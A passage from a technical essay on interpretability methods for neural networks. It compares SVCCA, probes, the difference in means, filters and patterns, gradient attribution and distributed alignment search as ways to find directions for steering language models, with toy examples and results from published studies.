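Researchers could settle this by deleting other directions that hold the same amount of variance and checking whether the damage is smaller. Deleting an equal number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did in BERT, is a weaker control because a random direction holds only an average share of the variance. The 25 directions in the CIFAR-10 test may also have worked well because they kept most of the variance.

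### Damage and control

Even if the variance were matched, the damage would show only that a direction carries something the decoder needs, not that pushing along it controls a chosen property. Mistakes of every kind lower BLEU, so this test favours directions whose removal does the most general harm over those with a specific effect.

The second SVCCA direction in the English–Spanish model, for example, detects the word "the". Removing it presumably makes it harder for the decoder to identify where a noun phrase begins and whether the phrase is definite. Pushing along this direction might make other words look more like "the", but that wouldn't help change the tense of a verb. The top direction tracks position in the sentence. Translation requires keeping track of position, but it isn't obvious what property of the translation should change if this signal were stronger or weaker.

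Some directions further down the list were better candidates for steering. The 16th and 19th seemed to detect the gender of the Spanish noun, and the 15th possibly detected plurals. When Bau and colleagues tried to control translations, they set the values of individual neurons that a classifier had selected, and they did not push along any of these directions.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ablates and steers the same direction d, which separates the languages a model can write in. The ablation sets the component along d to its mean, and the steering adds a multiple of the average distance between two languages. As a control, the paper adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. A similar test on the 16th SVCCA direction could show whether a gender signal shared by two translation models also controls the gender of the words they produce.

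### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

The idea that features shared between networks are important has carried over to language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.

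With so many neurons to choose from, some will match well by chance. The researchers therefore mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model at random and found the best match again. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models m:

ϱᵢ = average over m of [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ(i, mixed j)]

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) were universal, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. These neurons were usually inactive but occasionally responded strongly, and many had a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical text or to a comma before the current word. They also had unusually large weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of importance because training penalises large weights.

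The correlations show what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues had to examine outgoing weights, which CCA ignores, to learn how neurons affect the output. One neuron, for instance, makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. They also changed the activations of a few neurons directly and found that these neurons controlled how evenly the model distributes probability over possible next words.

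Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested the causal role of universal neurons as a group, using the same 0.5 threshold on five copies of the small model at three stages of training. Zeroing the universal neurons, which made up at most about 6% of the total, substantially changed the next-word predictions. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly had very little effect.

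The second result is hard to accept as stated. The other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it would be remarkable if removing them all barely affected a language model. The experimenters may have removed only a sample of them. The comparison also doesn't control for weight size. Universal neurons have larger weights than most, so a good control would be non-universal neurons with equally large weights. As with the translation models, the experimenters removed neurons but did not push their activations up or down, so the study doesn't show whether universal neurons are useful for steering.

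### Editing with cross-covariance

The mathematics of CCA can also compare two conditions within one network. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) does this to make a model more truthful or less biased. It uses three sets of activations: H from ordinary runs, H⁺ from demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, and H⁻ from demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour.

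The method computes the cross-covariance between H and H⁺ and takes its singular value decomposition. The leading singular vectors, U⁺, are the directions in which ordinary activations vary most strongly together with the good demonstrations. A second decomposition, with H⁻, gives leading vectors U⁻ for the bad ones. While the model runs, the method makes two edited versions of each activation:

h⁺ = U⁺U⁺ᵀh and h⁻ = h − U⁻U⁻ᵀh

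The first keeps only what varies with the good demonstrations, and the second deletes what varies most with the bad ones. The method then merges the two.

This decomposition omits whitening, step 3 of SVCCA, so it maximises the covariance uᵀΣ_XY t, which equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two readings. A direction with moderate correlation and high variance can therefore rank above one with near-perfect correlation and very low variance, and rescaling a neuron changes the result.

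Like SVCCA, spectral editing ignores outgoing weights when choosing directions. But it has two advantages over SVCCA for controlling a model. The demonstrations link the directions to a behaviour that someone wants to change, and the method is itself an intervention, so experimenters measure its effect on the output. Both edits are projections, so the method is closer to selective ablation than to steering.

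### Has anyone steered along CCA directions?

Apparently not. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that steers a model along directions from CCA or SVCCA. CCA remains in use as a measuring tool. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, for example, uses it to find which layers of speech models correlate best with the identity of sounds and words. (When one side of the comparison is a set of labels, CCA becomes equivalent to a linear classifier.)

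Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from these scores than the scores can support. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares attention patterns across a model's 24 layers as it reads chains of cause and effect in English and Chinese. The SVCCA similarity between ordinary and reversed chains was 0.64 in English and about 0.46 in Chinese, and the model's accuracy on the reversed chains was 88.5% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. From this, the paper suggests that the attention patterns are critical to causal reasoning. Like a high canonical correlation, a few similarity scores that rise and fall with accuracy can't establish that the patterns affect the model's reasoning.

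The closest work to steering along shared directions transfers steering vectors between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a linear map, plus a constant, from a small model's activations to a large model's, and uses it to convert steering vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gets its map from the vectors that models use to score possible next words, and uses it to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from versions with one and three billion parameters. These results are encouraging for the idea behind SVCCA because they suggest that different models share directions that affect behaviour. But both papers started with steering vectors and used the map only to convert them, whereas SVCCA would have to pick out the useful directions from all those that the models share.

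*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses mathematics closer to CCA. It finds, in closed form, a small subspace in which the target concept varies a lot but other classes vary little, and projects an ordinary steering vector onto it. In a toy experiment, the researchers planted an irrelevant topic in the training data, which weakened ordinary steering by 46% and the projected version by 12%. The method computes its covariances from labelled classes rather than from a second network, so it does not select directions by whether two networks share them.

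## Why can the direction that decodes best be a poor one to push along?

SVCCA does not use labels, so its directions need not correspond to the property someone wants to change. Researchers train a probe on that property, yet pushing along the probe's direction often fails too. One cause is that the probe has to cancel other variation in the neurons' activity to decode accurately, and it often does this by putting weight on neurons that carry no information about the property. Pushing along the probe's direction changes those neurons as well.

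### A network of two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations

h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n + e

Here z is the property, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n and e are independent, normally distributed noise with variances 1 and 0.25. The next layer outputs h₁ + h₂.

Only h₁ carries the property. The sign of h₁ matches z 84.1% of the time, and the rest of the time n is large enough to flip it. But h₂ contains the same n, so subtracting h₂ removes n and leaves h₁ − h₂ = z − e, whose sign matches z 97.7% of the time. The best weights, 5 on h₁ and −4 on h₂, do slightly better because they reduce e relative to z while leaving in only a little of n.

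| Direction | Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Accuracy | Change in output per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.781, −0.625 | 98.7% | 0.16 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.707, −0.707 | 97.7% | 0 |
| Difference in means | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Output gradient | 0.707, 0.707 | 68.6% | 1.41 |

Pushing along the plain subtraction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. Pushing along the best probe moves the output only a little. The difference in means decodes much worse than the best probe, but a unit step along it moves the output six times as far. The output gradient moves the output furthest but decodes worst, because it adds the two copies of n instead of cancelling them.

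Removing the probe's direction works poorly too. After we project it out, 88% of the property's contribution to the output remains, whereas projecting out the difference in means removes all of it. Swapping the components along the probe's direction between inputs with opposite values of z changes the output by only 0.24 on average, although the property makes a difference of 2.

Changing the next layer leaves the activations, and therefore the probe, unchanged, but it changes the effect of a step along the probe's direction. If the output were h₁ + 2h₂, a unit step would lower it by 0.47, when we wanted to raise it. If the output were 5h₁ − 4h₂, the probe's direction would match the output gradient, and no other step of the same length would raise the output more.

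### From least squares to the difference in means

The usual probes differ mainly in how they treat noise. Let d be the difference in means, and let S be the within-class covariance, which is the neurons' covariance matrix computed separately for each label and then averaged over the two. In the two-neuron network, d = (2, 0) and S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.25).

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the weights w that put the two class averages furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. It maximises

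(w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

and the solution is w = S⁻¹d, up to its length. In the example this is (10, −8), the best probe in the table.

Least squares fits w·h + b to labels of 0 and 1 by minimising the squared error. Its solution is w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix over all inputs and c holds each neuron's covariance with the label. If a share π of the inputs has the property, then c = π(1 − π)d and Σ = S + π(1 − π)ddᵀ. The second term of Σ changes only the length of the result:

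Σ⁻¹d = S⁻¹d / (1 + π(1 − π)dᵀS⁻¹d)

Least squares and LDA therefore give the same direction. Logistic regression does too, given enough data, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Sadeghi and Becker warn that this agreement fails when there are fewer examples than neurons and the classes are perfectly separable. A logistic probe with very little regularisation then tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

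Ridge regression regularises the probe by adding a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², to the squared error. This changes the direction to (S + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix (the scale of λ depends on conventions). When λ is very large, S has little effect and the direction approaches d. In the two-neuron network, the ridge weights are proportional to (1.25 + λ, −1), so the weight on h₂ shrinks relative to the weight on h₁ as λ grows. Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the probe's accuracy from 95.3% to 89.0%, but increases the effect of a unit step on the output from 0.51 to 0.80.

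We can also use the difference in means itself as a probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements in language models, calls this mass-mean probing.

CCA belongs to the same family. If we run it between the activations and a single column of labels y, it maximises the correlation

ρ = a·c / √(aᵀΣa · var(y))

and the maximum is again at a = Σ⁻¹c, the least-squares weights. So CCA with a binary label gives S⁻¹d. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) notes that with more than two classes, CCA gives the same projection as the multi-class form of LDA.

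SVCCA is in effect a set of probes trained to predict a second network's activations instead of a label. For each canonical pair, the first network's weights a are proportional to Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XY b, which are the least-squares weights for predicting the projection of the second network's activations onto b. These weights cancel noise in the same way as those of other probes.

The variance cut at the start of SVCCA acts as a form of regularisation. This is easiest to see in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions that the singular value decomposition returns. The readings along them are uncorrelated, so we can work out each weight separately, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, do for ridge regression on n examples. If component i has variance σᵢ² and covariance cᵢ with the target, the weights are:

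- Least squares: cᵢ / σᵢ²
- Ridge: cᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)
- Least squares after SVCCA's cut: cᵢ / σᵢ² for the k components it keeps, and 0 for the rest

Ridge gradually shrinks the weights of low-variance components, while SVCCA deletes those components and leaves the other weights unchanged. CCA also has a ridge version, described by Kornblith and colleagues and called the canonical ridge, which adds a constant to the squared singular values of each network's activations. With the strongest regularisation, according to *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), identity matrices replace the covariances within each set, so only the covariances between the two sets remain. With a binary label, this gives d, the difference in means. With two sets of activations, it gives the decomposition behind spectral editing, so spectral editing is related to SVCCA as the difference in means is to a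 least-squares probe.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and used the weights to locate mental processes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two electrodes, one recording a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both electrodes equally large weights even though the second records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who relied on these weights might cut in the wrong place.

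Haufe and colleagues call the weights w that extract a signal s = w·h a filter. A pattern is the vector p in the model h = ps + noise, and it shows how much each neuron changes when the signal changes. To turn a filter into its pattern, one multiplies by the covariance matrix of the data:

p = Σw / var(w·h)

In the two-neuron network, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.25), so the filter w = (5, −4) gives the pattern Σw = (6, 0), which has no weight on h₂. In general, the least-squares filter is a multiple of S⁻¹d, and its pattern is a multiple of the difference in means, d, because Σ(S⁻¹d) is always a multiple of d.

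Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels. The logistic regression filters had a correlation with the true pattern of only 0.44 without regularisation, and 0.65 or 0.76 with it, depending on the penalty. The patterns computed from those filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

The argument for steering with the pattern is that switching the property on changes the activations by d on average, so adding d to an activation makes the change that later layers would normally receive. This holds whatever units each neuron's activations are in. In the rescaling from the previous section, where a neuron's activations grow tenfold and its outgoing weight shrinks tenfold, the neuron's entry in d also grows tenfold, which keeps the effect of a step the same. The neuron's weight in a least-squares probe shrinks tenfold instead. Sadeghi and Becker had to account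 for this difference when they used linear maps to carry directions from one model to another. They sent steering directions through the map from the first model to the second, but probes through the transpose of the map from the second model to the first.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested filters and patterns in image classifiers. They changed one feature of an image, for example by printing a timestamp on it, and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier, although the classifier separated the images better. The definition of the true direction almost guarantees this result, since that direction was itself a difference between activations with and without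 the feature.

Their retraining test is more informative. The networks had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for diagnosing skin cancer, and Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the chosen direction. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with four kinds of filter. In two other networks, neither kind of direction lowered it by much. In one of them, ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on images with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, more than any filter did, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. Patterns seem to be better targets for this kind of correction, though not in every network, and they sometimes reduce accuracy on clean images.

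A pattern still contains no information about the later layers, which is why d gave no way to distinguish the idle copy from the working one in the three-neuron network. If sentences with plural subjects also tend to be longer, the difference in means for plurals will partly reflect sentence length, and the probe may too. Haufe and colleagues point out that the roles change when an experimenter controls brain activity to study its effect on behaviour. The experimenter then needs a model that predicts behaviour from activity. For an artificial network, the output gradient provides a local version of such a model.

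### What if we don't know how the network reads the property?

A blog post from EleutherAI, a research group, gives another argument for the difference in means. Suppose that later layers read the property as β·h, and that we don't know β. EleutherAI proves that β·d must be positive as long as β·h, plus some constant, predicts our labels better than a constant alone. If β·d were not positive, the average of β·h would be no higher with the property than without it, and under the usual loss functions β·h plus a constant could not then predict the labels better than a constant alone.

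A push along d therefore moves the network's output the right way for every β that meets the assumption. For any other direction, at least one such β makes the push move the output the wrong way. In the two-neuron network, this happens to the best probe's direction if the output is h₁ + 2h₂, even though the sign of that output predicts the property 62% of the time.

This worst-case guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. The effect could be tiny, and another direction could work much better for a particular network's β. The proof also assumes that the network reads the property linearly and uses something related to our labels, which is often what an experimenter wants to find out. Still, the guarantee is a reason to prefer d to the probe's weights as a default when only labelled activations are available.

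### Reading and changing birth years

Emneby and colleagues compared least squares, ridge regression and DAS on the same activations and targets. They used DAS, which trains a direction on the results of interchanges, as a reference for an effective direction.

Their first network was a transformer with four layers of 64 neurons that predicts symbols generated by a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The experimenters could calculate these probabilities exactly, and the correct prediction for any set of them. They trained probes to read the probabilities, then shifted the activations by the smallest amount that would change a probe's reading to a chosen target. The intervention error is the squared gap between the network's new prediction and the correct one for that target.

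The second network was Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023. The experimenters gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8. They then replaced one person's value along a direction with a second person's, calculated the average decade the model predicted, from 0 to 9, and compared it with the second person's birth decade.

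| Network and direction | Error in reading the target | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy: ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy: DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama: least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama: ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
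| Llama: DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(In the toy network, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two between the planes.)

In both networks, the least-squares direction decoded the target best but changed the output least. Its intervention error in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe decoded birth years less accurately but roughly halved the intervention error. Its direction was also only 26.3° from the DAS direction, although its weights came from decoding alone. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

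Least squares can give large weights to components that have nothing to do with the target. In a sample of n examples, such a component will still have a small covariance with the target by chance, typically σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The weight formula divides this covariance by σᵥ², giving a typical weight of σ_f/(σᵥ√n), so the less the component varies, the more weight it gets. Because its activations are so small, this weight hardly affects the prediction, but it does affect the direction. Once we scale w to length 1, these low-variance components can make up most of it.

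Testing the probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's hardly changed. But in the toy network, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, even though pushing along the least-squares direction had no effect on the output.

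Chance covariance from sampling cannot explain the toy result, because the main toy experiments used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave the cause open. A single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Activations that vary by a billionth may be mostly rounding error. If so, this experiment demonstrates the fragility of unregularised least squares more than how networks store information. The Llama result is closer to what researchers encounter in practice.

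Emneby and colleagues tested whether the heavily weighted components have an effect only in combination. They used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama and found no effective direction. A search of the top seven components in the toy network also found none. That search was nearly complete, since those seven held over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight. The Llama search was less complete, because its 100 components held only 34.8% and the rest was spread thinly over thousands of others.

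The study has other limits. It covers regression probes for numerical targets, whereas most probes in interpretability are logistic classifiers. It includes only one language model, and control was partial even with the best directions. An intervention error of 7.1 corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without any intervention. The experimenters chose λ by its intervention results, from about a dozen values. That leaves little room for overfitting, but they did not identify the good probe from the labels alone. In the toy network, choosing λ by accuracy would have selected least squares.

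### How much shrinkage is best?

In both networks, the intervention error fell as λ rose and then began to rise again, so less noise cancelling improved steering only up to a point. This suggests that the best direction for steering is not the limit of very large λ, which for a numerical target is the vector of covariances with the target, the counterpart of d.

The same formulas suggest that the reason is how each method treats chance covariance, which is proportional to σᵥ and so is largest in the components that vary most. Least squares and ridge divide each component's covariance by a quantity that grows with its variance, but the limit of large λ does not. The table shows the effect for three made-up components, with 8,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and a λ of 10,000, which worked best in Llama.

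| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight | Weight in the limit of large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.01 | 0.0001 (chance) | 1.12 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate, correlated at 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Loud, unrelated | 160 | 1.79 (chance) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.79 |

Only ridge gives the most weight to the useful component. Least squares favours the quiet, low-variance component, and the raw covariances favour the loud, high-variance one. A standard deviation of 160 is realistic, because the largest component in Llama had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge direction. The difference in means can also give too much weight to very loud components when there are few examples.

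Sadeghi and Becker examined the range from S⁻¹d to d in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for two properties: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They computed (S + λI)⁻¹d for 13 values of λ and also included d itself. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per neuron. To compare the directions fairly, they chose doses that changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

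Probing worked best near λ = τ, or up to about 3τ for sentiment, while steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the difference in means, d. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the effect of d, and no direction was clearly better than d. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as d, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better.

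Much of that sentiment result came from the experimental setup. The probes read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24, followed by a phrase for the model to complete. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The best direction for steering was still closer to d than the best direction for probing in all six combinations of model and property.

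A simple rule predicted most of these results. It assumes that only the part of a push along d affects the behaviour, so the effect of any direction, relative to that of d, is its cosine with d times the ratio of its allowed dose to that of d. The probes at λ = τ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with d, and the limit on side effects allowed them doses 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as for d. For truthfulness in Qwen, the rule predicts 33% of the effect of d, and the measured effect was 25%. Across the range of λ, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or more in all six cases.

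The rule underestimated the steering effects in Gemma, where d contains a large component that helps with neither probing nor steering. We would expect this if a large, useless component had entered the difference in means, though Sadeghi and Becker did not test whether it got there by chance. In the two-neuron network, the rule overestimates the effect. The best probe has a cosine of 0.78 with d but only 16% of the effect, because the rest of the push lowers h₂, which the output also uses.

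The study measured changes in the scores of answers or words at one main layer per model, and these scores can change without changing the model's answer. It also used closed-form directions rather than trained classifiers. Still, its results and the birth-year experiment suggest that the best direction for steering often needs more shrinkage than the best probe, and sometimes less than the difference in means.

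### When the choice of direction is not the problem

Logistic-regression weights and differences in means sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. At a cosine of 0.99, replacing one direction with the other is unlikely to make a failed experiment succeed. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable where the classes overlap, because it separates them better. Better separation is a good reason to use logistic regression for detecting honesty, but the filter argument is a reason to prefer the difference in means for steering.

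A push along a probe's direction can therefore fail for at least two reasons. The probe's weights may mostly cancel noise, or the network may not use the signal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a logistic probe to detect errors that propagate through a model's written reasoning, then steered along the probe's weights at strengths from −10 to 10. The effect was no different from that of random directions. The paper concludes that the probe reads a signal it cannot control. That is true of this direction, but a test along the difference in means from the same examples would have helped to separate the two explanations. Liu ran both tests on overthinking, and neither direction improved the model's accuracy, so the probe's noise cancelling can't have been the whole problem there.

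## What do gradients add, and where do they mislead?

Unlike the difference in means, gradients depend on the later layers, so they can distinguish a neuron the network uses from an unused copy. The output gradient is g = ∇F(h), where F(h) is an output score as a function of one layer's activation h. Researchers use gradients in three ways.

| Use | Formula | Result | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a direction | g = ∇F(h) | The most effective direction for a very small push | Concept activation vector testing (TCAV) compares a probe's direction with g |
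| As a score | g·(h_A − h_B) | An estimate of what an interchange would do | Attribution patching, integrated gradients |
| To train a direction | v ← v − η∇ᵥL(v) | A direction that lowers a chosen loss L, with step size η | DAS, trained steering vectors |

### The best direction for a small step

If we steer by αv, where v has length 1, the output becomes

F(h + αv) = F(h) + α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv + …

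where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When α is small enough, only the term α g·v matters. The dot product g·v equals the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and v, so it is largest when v points along g. No other direction raises the output faster at that point.

This result depends on the units of each neuron. In the tenfold rescaling from the earlier sections, the neuron's entry in g shrinks tenfold, although its role in the network hasn't changed.

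A gradient can also be large in a direction in which the network's activations don't normally vary, because it describes the effect of moving the activation whether or not any input moves it that way. In the three-neuron network from the first section, the gradient (0, 2, 1) gives the most weight to h₂, which is 0 for every input.

Real models show a similar mismatch. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied thirteen language models on tasks with two possible answers. They measured the angle between the output gradient and the average change in the last activation before the output when one input replaces another. The median angle was 79.7°, at which a small step along the average change has 18% of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. Most of what changes between inputs doesn't affect the choice between the two answers, and a step along the gradient mostly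 changes the activation in ways that switching inputs usually doesn't.

### Testing a concept with TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the gradient to test a direction that came from a probe. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, they would train a probe to separate the activations for striped things from those for random photographs, and take its direction v as the concept direction. For each zebra photograph x, they compute the directional derivative

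S(x) = ∇F(h(x))·v

where F is the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Because the score uses only the sign of S(x), a tiny slope counts as much as a steep one. A score of 1 means that a very small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score in every photograph, perhaps by a negligible amount. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that even a large S(x) shows only that the gradient and the concept direction agree, not how much the concept contributed to the decision.

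TCAV also has the same problems as the probe. In the two-neuron network with output h₁ + 2h₂, a step along the best probe lowers the output, so the TCAV score would be 0. A reader would conclude from this score that the property lowers the output, when it actually raises the output.

### From slopes to effects

We can bring in what the network normally varies by multiplying the gradient by a difference between two activations. To estimate the effect of replacing h_B with h_A, attribution patching computes

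g·(h_A − h_B) = g₁(h_A − h_B)₁ + g₂(h_A − h_B)₂ + …

with the gradient taken at h_B. In the three-neuron network, changing x from −1 to +1 changes the activation by (2, 0, 2). Multiplying this by the gradient entry by entry gives (0, 0, 2), which correctly assigns the whole effect to h₃. The gradient alone overrates h₂ and the difference alone overrates h₁, but their product makes neither mistake. It also doesn't depend on the neurons' units, since a tenfold larger activation and a tenfold smaller gradient cancel.

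The method also takes little compute, because one backward pass gives estimates for every component, whereas real interchanges need a separate run for each.

The estimate is exact only if the output is a linear function of the activation. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of the activation h, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), and h is 4. The output is 0.982 and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.018, which researchers call saturation. Moving h to −4 still changes the output by 0.964, because the path crosses the steep part of the curve.

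| Method | Estimated change from h = 4 to h = −4 |
|---|---|
| Actual change | −0.964 |
| Slope at 4, times −8 | −0.141 |
| The same, with the second-derivative term | −0.686 |
| Slope at the midpoint, times −8 | −2.000 |
| Average slope along the path, times −8 | −0.964 |

Saturation can also make the gradient rank neurons in the wrong order. If the output were σ(h₁) + 0.05h₂ and both neurons were at 4, the gradient would give h₂ almost three times as much weight as h₁. But moving h₂ to −4 would change the output by 0.4, less than half the effect of moving h₁ to −4.

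Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the input. They applied this method, integrated gradients, to inputs such as pixels, but it works for activations as well. With baseline h′, the score of neuron i is

(hᵢ − h′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + t(h − h′))/∂hᵢ dt

The scores of all the neurons add up to F(h) − F(h′), a property called completeness. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), integrated gradients resisted saturation much better than the gradient times the input.

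Completeness doesn't guarantee that each neuron's score equals the effect of ablating it. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the path, so it gets the whole score of 1 and the second gets 0. But setting either number to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

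### How large are the errors in language models?

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects and were, on average, about twice the actual size. The researchers examined some outliers and found that the output changed quickly at first, then levelled off, as they moved towards the other input. The estimate uses only the slope at the starting point, so it is too large when the curve starts steep and too small when it starts flat.

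Attention is a common source of underestimates. A softmax turns attention scores into weights between 0 and 1, and it behaves like a sigmoid when only one score changes. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates missed many important components because the softmax was saturated. It proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

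Flattening in later layers also matters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest actual effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of effects. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function barely predicted the curvature of the whole network, with a correlation of 0.04.

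Zhang and Wang therefore add the second-derivative term for the whole network, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation. The first-order estimate is probably unreliable when this term is large relative to it, so they flag any ratio above 0.3. In the sigmoid example, the ratio is 3.9. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one.

With five steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task about names in a sentence, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. Curvature may not explain the remaining error on factual recall. Integrating the gradient along one component's own path should give the exact effect if the steps are small enough, yet with ten steps it still left an error of 64% in Pythia-410M. Either ten steps were far too few or something else in the set-up caused most of the error.

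A researcher can also use gradients only to make a shortlist and then run real interventions. This may be enough if the errors are concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another.

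### Training a direction on interventions

Distributed alignment search doesn't have to predict the effect of an intervention from a slope, because it runs the intervention during training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network first rotates the input by 20°:

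h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and want to change only x₁ to 1, which should make the answer "true". Replacing h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1) gives an output of −0.26, so the answer stays "false". This fails because neither neuron represents x₁ alone. The direction (0.94, 0.34) does, so interchanging along it produces exactly the activation for (1, 1), and the output is 0.08, or "true".

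DAS finds such directions by gradient descent. For one direction, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, write its loss as

L(v) = −Σ log p(y_A | h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v)

Here y_A is the answer that input A calls for, and p is the probability that the model gives it after the interchange. The model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. A probe's loss, by contrast, is

L(w, b) = −Σ log q(y_B | w·h_B + b)

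where q is the probe's own prediction. The probe never runs the layers after h, so when its direction changes the model's answer, training did not guarantee that result. DAS trains on the same kind of outcome that an interchange test later measures, so its success is less surprising and should count for less as evidence.

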